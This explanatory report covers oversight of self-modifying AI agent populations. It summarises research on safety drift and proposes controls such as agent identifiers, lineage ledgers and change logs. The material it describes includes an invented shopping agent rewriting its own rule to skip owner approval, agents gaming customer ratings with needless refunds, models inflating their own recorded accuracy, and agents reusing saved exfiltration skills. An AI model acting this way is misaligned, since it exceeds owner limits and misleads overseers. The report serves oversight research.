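# Overseeing large populations of AI agents that modify themselves

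## What self-modifying agents are and why a population of them is hard to oversee

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools and acting on its surroundings. Most agents now run on a large language model, a neural network that reads the situation and picks the next step, such as opening a web page, filling in a form or sending a message. A chatbot stops after answering a question, whereas an agent asked to find a cheaper phone plan will compare offers, write to the provider and check the bill a month later. Economists have begun to study such systems as buyers and sellers. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues describe them in *The Coasean Singularity?* as market participants that act on behalf of human principals. An agent's owner is the person or firm it acts for.

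Many agents also change as they work. They keep notes on what went well, write small programs for later use and revise their own instructions, so an agent that passed its developer's tests in September may act differently in December even though the developer has not changed it. This problem is manageable with one agent but much harder with millions that belong to different people and trade and pass information to each other in the same place. An overseer, meaning anyone with both the duty and the power to check agents and stop them, then has to deal with changes that no person approved.

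### The four parts and the update rule

Two surveys of the research divide an agent in nearly the same way. Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, and Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, both separate the model, the text that the agent consults, its tools, and the structure that ties these together. In everyday terms:

- The **model** is the neural network itself. An agent changes it by training the network further on records of its own successful negotiations, and ends up a harder bargainer.
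- **Memory** is all the text the agent reads while it works, including saved notes, the owner's preferences and standing instructions. A new note that the owner is allergic to nuts is a change to memory.
- **Tools** are programs the agent can run. An agent that writes a currency converter and keeps it has changed its tools.
- **Workflow** is the program that fixes which step follows which. If it checks every price twice before paying, and the agent removes the second check to save time, the workflow has changed.

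Lin and colleagues classify instructions as memory or workflow according to their form. A written recipe is memory, because it affects behaviour only when the model reads it, while an executable sequence of steps is workflow. An agent that rewrites a sentence in its own instructions has therefore changed its memory. The form also affects what an overseer can undo. A person can read a sentence and put the old one back, but Lin and colleagues note that nobody can precisely reverse a change to the model's weights, the numbers inside the network.

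Both surveys describe the process of change with the same short rule, which in simplified notation is

θ′ = f(θ, τ, r)

Here θ (theta) is the agent's present state, including all four parts. The trajectory τ (tau) records what the agent has just observed and done and how it turned out. The feedback r may be a score, a written criticism or the result in the world. The procedure f uses these three inputs to produce θ′, the agent's new state. The next round starts from θ′, so changes build on earlier changes. An agent's lineage is the chain of versions and copies that descend from it.

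In a simple system, f stays fixed. For example, the developer might write a routine that summarises each day's work and give the agent no access to it. Lin and colleagues point out that, in general, parts of f are inside θ. An agent that can edit its workflow may therefore be able to edit the routine by which it learns. If it can, testing that routine in January gives little assurance about the one in use in March.

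Gao and colleagues add the designer's goal, which is to find an f that maximizes the sum of U over a series of tasks, where U scores how well the agent did each one. U can include speed, accuracy or robustness. Safe conduct counts only if somebody has included it in the score, and a shopping agent scored on low prices will improve at getting low prices.

Lin and colleagues count an agent as self-modifying only if it meets three conditions. Some signal must steer the change towards better performance, the change must persist into later sessions, and the agent must decide when and what to change without a person approving each step. A system that files every conversation and looks up old ones on demand meets the second and third conditions, but no signal steers the filing towards better performance, so it counts as record-keeping. InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI language model that learned from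 human ratings, met the first two conditions but not the third, because people ran each round of the process.

The earlier survey, by Gao and colleagues, uses a looser definition. It also requires lasting changes that come from the agent's own experience, but it places systems on a scale from "proto-evolution" to "strong self-evolution", and in 2025 it described full autonomy as an aspiration. The stricter test is easier to apply but is a poor guide to danger, because a bad entry in a plain log can mislead an agent just as much as a lesson it chose to keep. Self-modification, then, is a lasting change that an agent makes to its model, memory, tools or workflow, guided by some signal and without approval of each step.

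### A week in the life of a shopping agent

The steps can look ordinary. In an invented example, a household has a shopping agent with a standing instruction to ask before any purchase above $50.

On Monday a printer cartridge arrives nine days late and the owner complains. The agent stores the lesson that it should buy only from sellers with at least 500 reviews. In the rule, τ is the order and the late delivery, r is the complaint, and memory is the only part of θ that changes.

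On Wednesday another household's agent offers it a script that calculates a product's average price over the past thirty days. The agent tries the script on the weekly groceries, pays 6% less than usual and adds the script to its tools.

On Friday the agent reviews its week and finds that two discounts expired while it waited for the owner to reply. It rewrites its instruction so that it must ask before any purchase above $50 unless the seller has at least 500 reviews and the price is at least 10% below the thirty-day average. On Saturday it buys a $180 coffee machine without asking. The seller has 2,000 reviews, and the script reports an average price of $210.

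Each change had a sensible reason, but together they have made the household's spending limit depend on a borrowed script that nobody in the house has read. If the script overstates past prices, the limit will not protect anyone. Deleting Monday's lesson would not restore the limit, because Friday's wording would still be in place. To see what has happened, the owner would need a reason to check and a baseline, which is a fixed, tested version of the agent to compare with later ones. Researchers have measured declines in safe behaviour caused by an agent's own modifications, which they call safety drift.

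### What a shared marketplace adds

A marketplace is a shared environment in which one agent's actions change what others see or can do. All the agents in it make up a population, whoever owns them. Their separate ownership, and not their number alone, makes them hard to oversee. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu et al., 2026) gives the example of a programming team in which one agent plans, another carries out the plan and a third reviews. These agents share a goal, and a firm that runs such a team can halt all of it. In a market, each agent pursues its own owner's interest and can ignore or even undermine the marketplace's purpose. No owner has authority over another owner's agents, so a correction made by one owner does not reach the rest of the population.

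The script from Wednesday has no such limit. If every agent that holds it passes it to two new agents each week, one copy becomes 59,049 after ten weeks. This figure is calculated rather than measured, and real copying would slow down as the market filled up. Still, an overseer would need to trace the script instead of inspecting agents one household at a time.

Competition can also change which agents make up the population. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) cites preliminary studies in which more capable assistants negotiated better deals for their users. An owner whose agent keeps stopping for permission and missing discounts has a reason to switch to another owner's agent or copy its settings. When people use, copy or fund some variants more than others, the mix of agents shifts. This selection can happen without anyone planning it. Whether it favours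 unsafe variants depends on what buyers can observe and who pays for the harm.

Tomašev and colleagues also give an example of how one bargain can affect a later transaction. Two agents, acting for different people, want the same holiday accommodation on the same date and negotiate through a third agent that handles the booking. One gives way, and the other compensates it in a currency that agents use among themselves. The agent that gave way can then spend the money on another request that matters more to its owner. Someone who studied only that later purchase would not know that the money came from a negotiation over a holiday. A population can also show collective behaviour, meaning patterns across the whole group that testing its members one at a time would miss.

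Tomašev and colleagues use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents transact with one another. The name comes from the closed areas in which programmers run software they do not yet trust. Such economies vary in two ways. They can be intentional, meaning somebody builds them for a purpose, or emergent, meaning they grow up because many people adopt agents. They can also be more or less permeable, depending on how much they and the human economy can affect each other. A closed test market with play money would be intentional and impermeable. Agents that shop on ordinary websites with real money form an emergent and permeable economy, and Tomašev and colleagues concede that at this extreme the sandbox is simply the existing economy with agents in it.

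The distinction matters for oversight because a sealed market would keep a crash inside it. Tomašev and colleagues cite as a warning the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading is thought to have set off a sudden collapse in share prices. But a fully sealed market would be useless, since its agents could buy nothing that anybody wants. The realistic choice is how much to seal it, for instance by giving agents a separate currency and controlling its exchange for ordinary money. No single firm or government can decide how permeable the market will be, because that depends on what everybody does. For that reason, Tomašev and colleagues expected an emergent and permeable economy unless something changed.

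### Agents in use at the end of 2026

Events have so far followed that default. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) wrote that capable agents might spread through the economy over the coming decade. In September 2026 Meta released Muse, a personal agent that can browse, send email, negotiate and buy things. By 21 October, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set one up, according to *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026). A quarter of them used it daily. Shopping was the most common use, with an average purchase of over $200.

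An agent may sit idle after someone sets it up. The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* reports, from internal Meta data, that some weeks after the launch just over 3 million people gave Muse a prompt in a week and just over 4 million used it in some way. These figures are more useful than the 10 million for studying how agents affect a market.

OpenAI's competing agents, Dots, came out on 29 September for subscribers to its more expensive Pro plan. On 2 December, OpenAI opened them to the cheaper Plus plan worldwide and switched them on by default for large organisations on its Enterprise plan (*Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*). Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, adds that Plus users pay nothing extra and that those in the United States can now have purchases completed inside ChatGPT with their approval. This shows how many people could have a Dot, but not how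 many Dots are at work.

Most of these agents affect one another only indirectly. Each Muse runs on its own cloud machine, which other people's agents can't reach, so it affects them mainly through the stock it buys up, the prices it helps to move and the messages it sends. Lee and colleagues argue that no full society of agents exists yet, and observe that chatbots serve billions of people without influencing one another over time. Consumer agents do influence one another, though perhaps not much. The Personal Agent Protocol, a standard that Meta is developing with partners including Shopify and Walmart, may increase that influence by letting people's agents deal directly with those of businesses. It would make the market more intentional but just as permeable. Osmonbekov reports that Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, expects uneven adoption because some businesses are wary of giving up their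 relationship with customers.

What these agents change about themselves is much narrower than what research systems can change.

| Part | A research system that changes it | Who changes it in consumer products |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Self-rewarding language models, which train on answers they have scored themselves | The developer |
| Memory | Reflexion, which stores written criticism of its own attempts | The agent, automatically; the owner can correct it |
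| Tools | Voyager, which writes programs and saves them for reuse | Mainly the owner, by connecting apps and granting access |
| Workflow | Gödel Agent, which rewrites its own code | The developer; ChatGPT users can also set up reusable "skills" |

The evidence that agents modify their own memory is fairly clear. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent that learns from conversations and acts on details its owner mentioned once. According to OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese launch page, Dots learn continuously from feedback and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. Automatic memory is also used outside agents. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a system that builds up memories in ChatGPT, which has hundreds of millions of users. These memories persist, and nobody approves each entry. It is less clear how strongly a signal steers the changes, so these products meet the strict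 definition only weakly, and only for memory, one of its four parts.

But stronger forms of self-modification now exist outside laboratories. Lin and colleagues class two open-source frameworks, OpenClaw and Hermes, as self-evolving, and SiliconANGLE named OpenClaw among the viral agents that compete with Muse. Anyone can install such software on their own machine, so no company is well placed to count the copies.

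What the shopping agent did on Monday is already normal in consumer products, while what it did on Wednesday and Friday belongs to research and open-source systems. Large companies have also tried to block Friday's step. Muse asks its owner before it makes a purchase, and a separate agent, the Sentinel, must approve whatever leaves the machine for the internet. Meta keeps the Sentinel apart from Muse at the system level, so Muse would not switch off the check by rewriting its own notes. These protections apply when Muse acts, and they do much less to prevent a poor lesson in its memory from leading it to recommend the wrong seller and its owner to approve the purchase.

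### Who could oversee them, and what they can see

The owner, the developer of the model, the platform operator and the regulator could each oversee the agents, but none of them has complete information. Tomašev and colleagues argue more generally that perhaps no party can observe the overall state of a system whose agents answer to many people and organisations.

An agent's owner sees more of it than anyone else does. Meta gives each Muse user a complete audit trail of what the agent has done and plans to do, and the user can tell it to forget things. Owners of Dots set goals and limits, and OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) lists custom rules and a separate check before a Dot acts. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains how to review, change or remove what ChatGPT remembers, but Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* reports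 that OpenAI admits users cannot see all of it. Owners learn nothing about other people's agents. The household with the coffee machine could find Friday's new wording if it looked, but it could not tell how many other households have the same script.

A developer could find that out, at least among its own agents, by comparing millions of them, but only if it can read what they store. Meta keeps the data on each Muse machine away from its advertising systems, and people can opt out of having their interactions used to train its models. In September it announced a version, due later in the year, that would encrypt the whole machine with a key that only the owner holds, so that not even Meta could see inside. The case for this is strong when an agent reads its owner's mail and handles payments. But nobody could then compare memories across the population, and oversight would depend on the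 Sentinel in each machine and on whatever can be learned from outside.

The platform operator, the body that runs the shared environment and sets its rules, has that outside view. A marketplace can record the bids, messages, orders and complaints of every agent that enters, whichever company made it, but it has no access to the agents' memory or instructions. It would log the coffee machine as an ordinary sale by a seller with good reviews. The operator still has broad powers. According to Lee and colleagues, a platform's rules determine which actions agents may take, what information they can see, how disputes end and the penalties for violations. On the open web, where agents deal with one another through whatever channels they find, often nobody has this role. Meta may take on part of it through the new protocol, while also being a developer. It also plans to charge businesses a fee when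 Muse helps to complete a sale, which would give it a financial interest in the volume of trade it would be helping to oversee.

A regulator starts with the least information of the four. It has no ongoing access to an owner's machine, a developer's servers or a marketplace's logs, so it works from complaints, public statements and records it can legally demand. It is also the only one whose authority can extend to the other three, but to use that authority it has to know which records to ask for, and from whom.

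## How agents become less safe as they modify themselves

The failure of the household's spending limit was invented, but researchers have measured similar declines in safety in working systems. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest experiments. The researchers let agents change their model, memory, tools or workflow, one at a time, and compared the agents' behaviour before and after. Safety fell in all four cases. Later studies found the same decline in most newer models, but not all.

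In most of the experiments, an agent improves itself on harmless work, such as fixing software bugs. Researchers then test it on a benchmark, a fixed set of requests, many of them harmful, and count how often it refuses. Somebody with bad intentions still has to make the harmful request, but the agent can become less safe without anyone interfering with its learning, so keeping intruders out of its memory would not prevent the problem. In some experiments the test request is harmless too, and the agent does damage while trying to help.

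### Training on its own exercises

Absolute-Zero is a training method in which a single model writes coding puzzles, tries to solve them and learns from whether its answers are correct. Shao and colleagues tested four models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 7 or 14 billion parameters, before and after this training. On the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, the share of answers that the benchmark's own classifier judged safe fell by 4.5 to 7.8 percentage points. The drop was much larger on RedCode-Gen, a set of 160 requests for malicious programs such as viruses and ransomware. With GPT-4o as the judge, the smaller coding model's refusal rate fell from 31.3% to 0.6%, or one request.

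To see when the decline happened, the researchers ran the training on two of the 7-billion-parameter models for 200 steps and tested them every ten steps. Safety declined gradually throughout the run, so an overseer would have found no single bad update to reverse.

Another system, SEAgent, operates a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. It trains on increasingly difficult tasks that a second model sets. On 140 cases from RiOSWorld, a safety benchmark for such agents, it completed unsafe actions in 39.5% before training and 55.3% afterwards. The rate rose from 18.2% to 71.4% in cases with phishing websites but fell in cases with CAPTCHAs.

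The coding puzzles contained nothing obviously harmful. Shao and colleagues suggest that developers add safety late in training and that it stays shallow, so further training towards another goal weakens it. This explanation fits Absolute-Zero, where the reward depended on the puzzles and nothing encouraged the model to keep refusing harmful requests, but they did not test the hypothesis.

Harm can also occur during training. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Half*, trained eight small models on coding problems by running their programs and rewarding correct ones. They added background to the prompt, such as a statement that poor results might lead the developers to abandon the model. Llama-3.1-8B wrote harmful code in 74.4% of training runs, although it was not rewarded for doing so. The rate was much lower, at 5.8%, for Qwen3-8B when it reasoned before answering. Some models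 inflated their own recorded accuracy. The percentages overstate how common the behaviour is, because the researchers wrote the prompts to provoke it and counted a run as harmful if it contained even one incident. Still, an agent that trains on code it executes may be able to alter the records that people use to follow its training.

### Remembering how to carry on

Shao and colleagues tested SE-Agent, a coding agent that writes down strategies from its past attempts. It ran on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a far larger model than those in the training experiments. After three rounds of work on 50 real software problems, its refusal rate on RedCode-Gen fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and its attack success rate, the share of requests it fulfilled, rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The remaining quarter of its answers were neither refusals nor successes.

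The model's weights stayed the same throughout, so the cause had to be in the prompt. But the prompt was also longer and told the agent to learn from earlier successful tasks, so the comparison could not show whether the remembered strategies themselves caused the harm.

In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models memories of harmless tasks only, and all seven became less safe on each of three benchmarks. To check whether the longer instructions alone could explain this, they replaced the memories with padding of the same length for five of the models. On a web-browsing benchmark, GPT-4o carried out 37% of the harmful requests without memories, 51% with them and 38% with padding. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 17%, 22% and 17%. The decline in safety therefore came mainly from the content of the memories rather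 than the added length.

The proposed explanation is that experience from ordinary work teaches agents how to finish tasks but almost never how to decline them. For example, a household robot's note on lighting a flame helps it cook dinner, but also helps it carry out a request to burn something it shouldn't. Agents became less safe as they gathered more notes, even though each note was harmless, and safety was still declining in runs of more than 800 steps.

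Some of the measured drift comes from agents becoming more competent rather than less cautious, though the resulting harm is just as real. Zhao and colleagues read through the cases in which an agent had turned from safe to unsafe, and found that in some, memory had only taught the agent to format its output properly. Before that, the agent had done no harm because it had failed at the task. On the household benchmark, this accounted for 18% to 39% of the safe-to-unsafe cases, depending on the model.

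### How a refund becomes a policy

A customer-service agent can become less safe without receiving any harmful requests. Shao and colleagues gave agents a memory in the format of AgentNet, a system that stores past successes and failures and retrieves them for new tasks. The prompt defined success as a customer satisfaction score of at least 90, and the memory listed how often each action had achieved that score.

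Suppose the agent has handled 40 conversations. Ten customers had broken goods and received refunds, and nine of them gave a score of 90 or more. The other 30 had questions and received explanations, and 15 of them gave a score that high. The memory shows a success rate of 90% for refunds and 50% for explanations. Both figures are correct, but they don't show that the rates differ because the refunds went to customers with broken goods.

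Next, a customer asks about the shop's exchange policy. An agent that chooses the action with the best record offers a refund, although the customer only wanted information. The customer takes the money and gives a score of 95. The record for refunds is now ten out of 11, or 91%, and the agent's memory contains its first unnecessary refund. Each repetition adds another, while the agent tries explanations less often and so has fewer chances to improve their record. In the update rule θ′ = f(θ, τ, r), the feedback r includes the customer's satisfaction but not the shop's loss, so the agent comes to offer every customer the refund that worked for broken goods.

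Shao and colleagues tested this kind of shortcut with 40 hand-written cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the agent a memory of three successes and three failures, along with a new request. Gemini 2.5 Pro and a human judge assessed the agents' decisions. Without the memory, none of the seven models made an unsafe decision. With it, GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the past ratings against the interests of the user or the firm in more than 60% of cases. In a medical example, the agent responded to a user with a gunshot wound by offering reassurance and suggesting deep breathing.

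They also simulated 100 rounds of customer service in which the agent built up its own memory. Safety held steady until round 60, when it collapsed. According to the logs, in the preceding ten rounds the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it. So memory can change an agent abruptly, whereas self-training reduced safety gradually.

That simulation is weak evidence about how often this would happen in a real shop. It followed one model and used ten test questions at a time. The published instructions for the simulated customer also describe someone who gives high marks only if a sales representative lies about a drone. Those instructions seem to be for a sales scenario, but if similar ones produced the service ratings, the feedback rewarded bad conduct from the start.

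### Tools and procedures that outlive their purpose

An agent that writes a tool usually tries it on the task at hand and keeps it if it works, but the next task may be more dangerous. In one of Shao and colleagues' tests, the agent first unpacks an ordinary archive and may save a program for doing so. It then must unpack a second archive, which might contain a file set to be written to a sensitive part of the computer. A program that never checks where it writes files can overwrite something important.

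Eight models attempted 25 pairs of tasks, in which the agent could reuse a tool saved from the first task in the second, and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the results. On average, the agents behaved unsafely in 65.5% of the second tasks. The saved tool was faulty in 34.5% of the second tasks, and in another 31% the tool was sound but the agent left out a check when using it. A tool can also be adequate for one job and harmful in another. In a separate example, an agent wrote a program that removed names and phone numbers from customer records, then used it on medical records, where it left in the ages and postal codes that could identify patients.

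These numbers don't isolate the effect of reuse. An agent that wrote new code for the second task might well have made the same mistakes, and the main results don't include that comparison. The prompt also promised a reward for creating helpful tools and $1,000,000 for a correct answer, neither of which encourages caution.

Tools from strangers pose a different risk, because an attacker may have hidden malicious code in them. Shao and colleagues hid such code in eight popular software projects, in 371 variations, and asked agents to turn the projects into tools. The most careful model refused 7.28% of the time. The instructions had told the agents to rely mainly on each project's description and to use the code only for reference, which makes the low refusal rate less surprising.

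In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied skills, the written procedures an agent saves for later tasks. In their example, a user asks a coding agent to make a script that sends private settings files to a team address, and to save this as the standard method. Much later, somebody asks only for the standard scripts, and the agent sends the files out again. They tested 21 combinations of agent and learning method, all on the model MiniMax-M2.7. Every combination saved unsafe skills, and 15 repeated the harm in a new session with innocent requests. The unsafe lessons came from deliberately malicious tasks, so the result shows that bad lessons can persist but is little evidence of how often ordinary work produces them.

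### A workflow that picks the fullest answer

The program AFlow searches for better workflows. It writes each one as code, tries it on a set of tasks and builds on those that score well. Shao and colleagues started it from a single step that answered coding questions, with Qwen2.5-72B as the model, and ran it for 20 rounds. On the RedCode-Gen benchmark, refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6% and successful attacks rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

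The winning workflow looked harmless. It produced three answers independently and then chose one, favoring detailed solutions. In one case, it chose a program that contacted an attacker's server over one that only printed a message.

This is dangerous because it can make refusals much rarer. If each answer independently had a 36.3% chance of being a refusal, and the workflow refused only when all three answers were refusals, it would refuse 4.8% of the time (0.363³). That is close to the measured 5.6%, but the match may be partly luck. One model's three answers to the same request tend to agree, which would make the workflow refuse more often than this calculation predicts, so other features of the new workflow may also have lowered the rate.

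### How much safety the remedies restored

Shao and colleagues tried a simple remedy for each part. They gave the model a short round of safety training, told the agent to treat its memories as references and decide independently, and added a safety reminder to the workflow step that chooses an answer.

| Part and measure | Before self-modification | After | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: safe answers (7-billion-parameter base model) | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
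| Memory: refusals of malicious coding requests | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory: unsafe decisions based on past ratings | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Workflow: refusals of malicious coding requests | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

The extra training recovered about 70% of the lost safety, though the loss had been small. The reminders recovered between 24% and 28%. A warning worked much better against malicious software projects, raising Qwen3-235B's refusal rate from 7.28% to 69%. The model could probably recognise many of those threats once prompted to look, but there is less to recognise in a refund that customers have always liked.

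Shao and colleagues proposed two checks on tools that agents write themselves, a security scan before the agent saves a tool and another check before it uses the tool again, but tested neither. Mao and colleagues tested a similar system for skills, called SafeEvolve. One component looks for unsafe passages in each new skill, and another may only delete or narrow them. The system also records what happens when the agent uses a skill, and retires skills that keep causing harm. In the agent OpenClaw, SafeEvolve cut harm in later sessions from 21.3% to 4.0%, but made the agent somewhat less useful in those sessions because some deleted steps had been necessary. A variant that first replayed harmless tasks kept usefulness within 1.3 points of the unprotected agent and still cut harm by 16 points.

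Another option is to let the agent remember its refusals. Zhao and colleagues found that this limited the rise in harmful behaviour, but the agents then refused more harmless requests. An owner might respond by deleting the memories of refusals.

### Repeats on newer models

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reran the test of rating shortcuts on 11 newer models. Ten of them became less safe with the memory in at least three of the four fields. In customer service, GPT-5.2 made no unsafe decisions without the memory and made them in every case with it, but in finance it made none either way. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no unsafe decisions in any field, with or without the memory.

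This check used the same design and the same AI judge, and an earlier edition came partly from the laboratory where Shao and several co-authors work, so it was not independent. Each field also appears to have had only ten cases. Even so, the result for Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows that drift caused by past ratings is avoidable, though not that the model resists drift in general. The same model reused its own tools unsafely in 40% of 25 cases, and Zhao and colleagues found that memories of harmless browsing made it more willing to carry out harmful requests.

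In *SEABench*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) objected that Shao and colleagues had shown lower average safety without tracing particular failures to particular changes. They built 48 sequences of tasks for a personal assistant agent with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, finances and health records. The agent could modify itself during the first half of a sequence, then took safety tests with modification switched off. An otherwise identical agent that could not modify itself took the same tests. A failure counted only if this second agent stayed safe and a judging model could trace the failure to an earlier change.

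Agents running on GPT 5.6 Luna, Grok 4.3 and Kimi K2.5 developed safety failures, whether they changed their instructions, their memory or their tools. In all but one combination of model and type of change, the self-modifying agents also completed more tasks than the unchanged agents. This is the best evidence that agents running on recent models can become less safe without an attacker. It does not show how often this happens, because the method revised the tasks in search of failures and favoured tests that the unchanged agent passed.

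Drift can also look like a sensible saving of effort. In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) gave agents maths problems and a calculation tool that carried a penalty 0.5 units larger than reasoning alone. A correct answer earned 1.2 units on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one, so the tool was worth using only if it raised the chance of success by more than 42 percentage points on an easy problem or 10 on a hard one. After a run of easy problems, agents rightly stopped using the tool, but they failed to resume when the problems became hard. Over five rounds, a version of Qwen3-4B with extra training in using the tool went from using it on 57.3% of hard problems to 17.2%. Its accuracy fell from 59.2% to 45.2%, below that of the version without the extra training.

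Han and colleagues describe this as tipping, a sudden switch from trained behaviour to whatever the environment rewards. Their single-agent figures look more like a gradual decline, with some models partly recovering between rounds. The experiment measures reliability, not harm, but it suggests that training a good habit before release gives limited protection if later experience rewards dropping it.

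*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* reports one case in which self-modification made agents harder to attack. OpenClaw agents spent 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and could rewrite the file that holds their core instructions. Researchers then gave one agent's rewritten file to four models and tested them on 30 web pages with hidden malicious instructions. Attacks succeeded less often against all four. The success rate against Qwen3-32B fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, but two of the models improved by only one page. The agent had probably absorbed ideas about safety from Moltbook, where 34 of the 100 most popular posts discussed it. On a forum full of other advice, the agent might have become less safe.

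The OpenClaw agents also saved what they learned in Python code, but the researchers tested only the instruction file because the other changes were hard to reproduce. AFlow's workflow search is therefore the closest these studies come to a safety test of an agent that rewrites its own code.

### Which results probably apply to current agents

These results show more reliably that safety declines than by how much. Many of the test cases are hand-made, and how often an agent refuses requests for ransomware is a poor guide to how a shopping agent will handle a family's money. The use of AI judges is a smaller concern. Mao and colleagues had people label 450 records of agent behaviour, and an independent AI judge agreed with the majority on 93.6% of them, about as often as two people agreed with each other.

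The findings on memory are the most likely to apply to other agents. Three research groups found drift in agents whose weights never changed, including in models released as late as 2026, and this drift can occur in any agent that reads notes about its past work. Muse and Dots both keep such notes, but their drift may well be milder because much of what they store is about the owner's preferences rather than how to finish tasks. The refund shortcut is a greater risk for business agents that learn from customer ratings.

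Unsafe reuse of tools is probably a problem for OpenClaw and similar software, which can save its own programs. It is probably much less of a problem for consumer products, where the owner mainly decides what the agent can connect to. The workflow result comes from one model and one search, though any search that rewards only task scores could go wrong in the same way.

Results on self-training are the hardest to extrapolate to consumer agents, because the models were small and some had not received the safety training that a commercial product gets. The companies that make consumer agents also control the agents' training and can test a new model before releasing it.

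The main experiments also kept the learning procedure fixed, but a more capable agent might rewrite it too. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) points out that a benchmark can record every change an agent makes and still miss drift, because the criterion for accepting changes may have shifted as well.

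## Recording and testing changes before they take effect

An overseer has the best chance of stopping this drift before a change reaches real customers. The procedure has six steps: give each agent an identifier that can be traced to its owner, log every change and its source, sort changes by what they can affect, test the important ones, release them to a few users first, and keep an earlier version to restore if needed. Software companies have worked roughly this way for decades. The procedure is harder to follow with agents because they write their own changes and may write one every day.

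Some agents could also rewrite the check, so *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) recommends that whoever proposes a lasting change should have no power to approve it.

### An identifier that leads to an owner

An agent identifier is a label attached to an agent's actions, such as an extra line in an order the agent sends to a shop. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, proposed such labels and described the main choices: which actions carry the label, who can read it, and how precisely it identifies an agent. A label that only marks the customer as an AI agent is easy to add and reveals little, but nobody can use it to trace a faulty agent. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, recommend a separate identifier for every running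 copy of an agent, linked to a named person responsible for it. Without separate identifiers, several agents may share one account, and nobody can tell which one placed a bad order.

Precise labels reduce privacy. Chan and colleagues point out that information about an agent can also be information about its user, and a permanent label that every shop could read would let shops combine their records of a household's purchases. One compromise is a registry that holds the owner's name and releases it only to an investigator with a compelling reason.

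The label also has to show which version of the agent is acting. This takes more than a fingerprint, a short code that a computer calculates from the agent's files and that changes if anyone alters a single character. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, explain that a fingerprint can't serve as an identity because the same files can run twice at once, or run again after someone has withdrawn the agent's permissions. In their example, an agent with permission to spend 100 units makes two modified copies of itself. Each copy passes its check and inherits the limit, so together they can spend 200.

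One proposal is to keep a lineage record, in which each version of an agent has an entry with its fingerprint, its one parent and a serial number that is never reused. Copies must divide what remains of the parent's budget, so if the parent has spent 30 of its 100 units, two copies might get 35 each. The system switches the parent off and the copies on in a single step, so that the parent and its copies can never spend at the same time.

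Zhu and Wang prove that copying cannot increase the total under these rules, as long as every payment goes through the ledger and every copy is recorded in it. Their prototype made the right decision in all 32 test cases in each of two set-ups. This is good evidence that the software follows the rules, but the assumption about payments is much harder to satisfy on the open web than in one company's system.

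### Logging each change and its source

Gong and colleagues would link each accepted change to its source, the test evidence, whoever verified it, any change in permissions and whatever depends on it. For the shopping agent that loosened its own spending limit, the entry might look like this:

| Field | Friday's change |
|---|---|
| Parent | Version 41, from Wednesday |
| What changed | The rule on when to ask the owner |
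| Source | The agent's weekly review, after two discounts expired |
| Depends on | Wednesday's price script and Monday's 500-review rule |
| Permissions | Some purchases above $50 no longer need approval |
| Tests and approver | None |

The last two lines would have been enough reason to stop the change. If the price script later turns out to be faulty, an overseer can use the line on dependencies to search for every version that relies on the script. The overseer should keep versions that have passed a new test separate from untested ones.

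A record of sources can also stop agents from treating each other's mistakes as evidence. Reid and colleagues describe four agents organising an event, one of which, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. Another agent could not find the list and created an empty file with its name. Agents that found the file took it as proof that the list existed, and they spent four days looking for it while people told them it wasn't real. A note of who had created the file, and on what evidence, would have distinguished it from a real list.

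Full records of an agent's actions help an investigator most, but they take up storage, require skilled people to read them and expose more of the owner's life. Agents modify themselves much less often than they act, so it makes sense to log every change in full and only a summary or sample of the actions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends the version-control software that programmers already use for recording changes, which stores each addition, edit and deletion with its time and author.

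Software outside the agent should write the log, since some models in the training experiments inflated their own recorded accuracy. An overseer can then check the log with little effort by comparing the running agent's fingerprint with the one in the latest entry. If they differ, a change went unrecorded.

The log should include rejected changes too. Gong and colleagues give the example of two proposed changes, one leading to harmful actions 10% of the time and the other 30%. Choosing between them at random would give an average of 20%. A rule that always accepts the second adds ten percentage points of risk compared with random choice, and nobody could discover this from the accepted change alone.

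### Sorting changes by what they can affect

*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) divides changes into six overlapping classes and suggests a typical response to each. The examples here come from the shopping agent.

| What changes | Example | Typical response |
|---|---|---|
| Model, instructions or memory | A new rule about which sellers to trust | Measure the agent's behaviour again |
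| Tools and access | A borrowed price script | Work out again what the agent can do, then narrow its permissions or ask the owner |
| Delegation | A new helper agent that compares prices | Give the helper only the permissions its task needs |
| Stage of the task | A move from browsing to buying | Put an explicit gate between the two |
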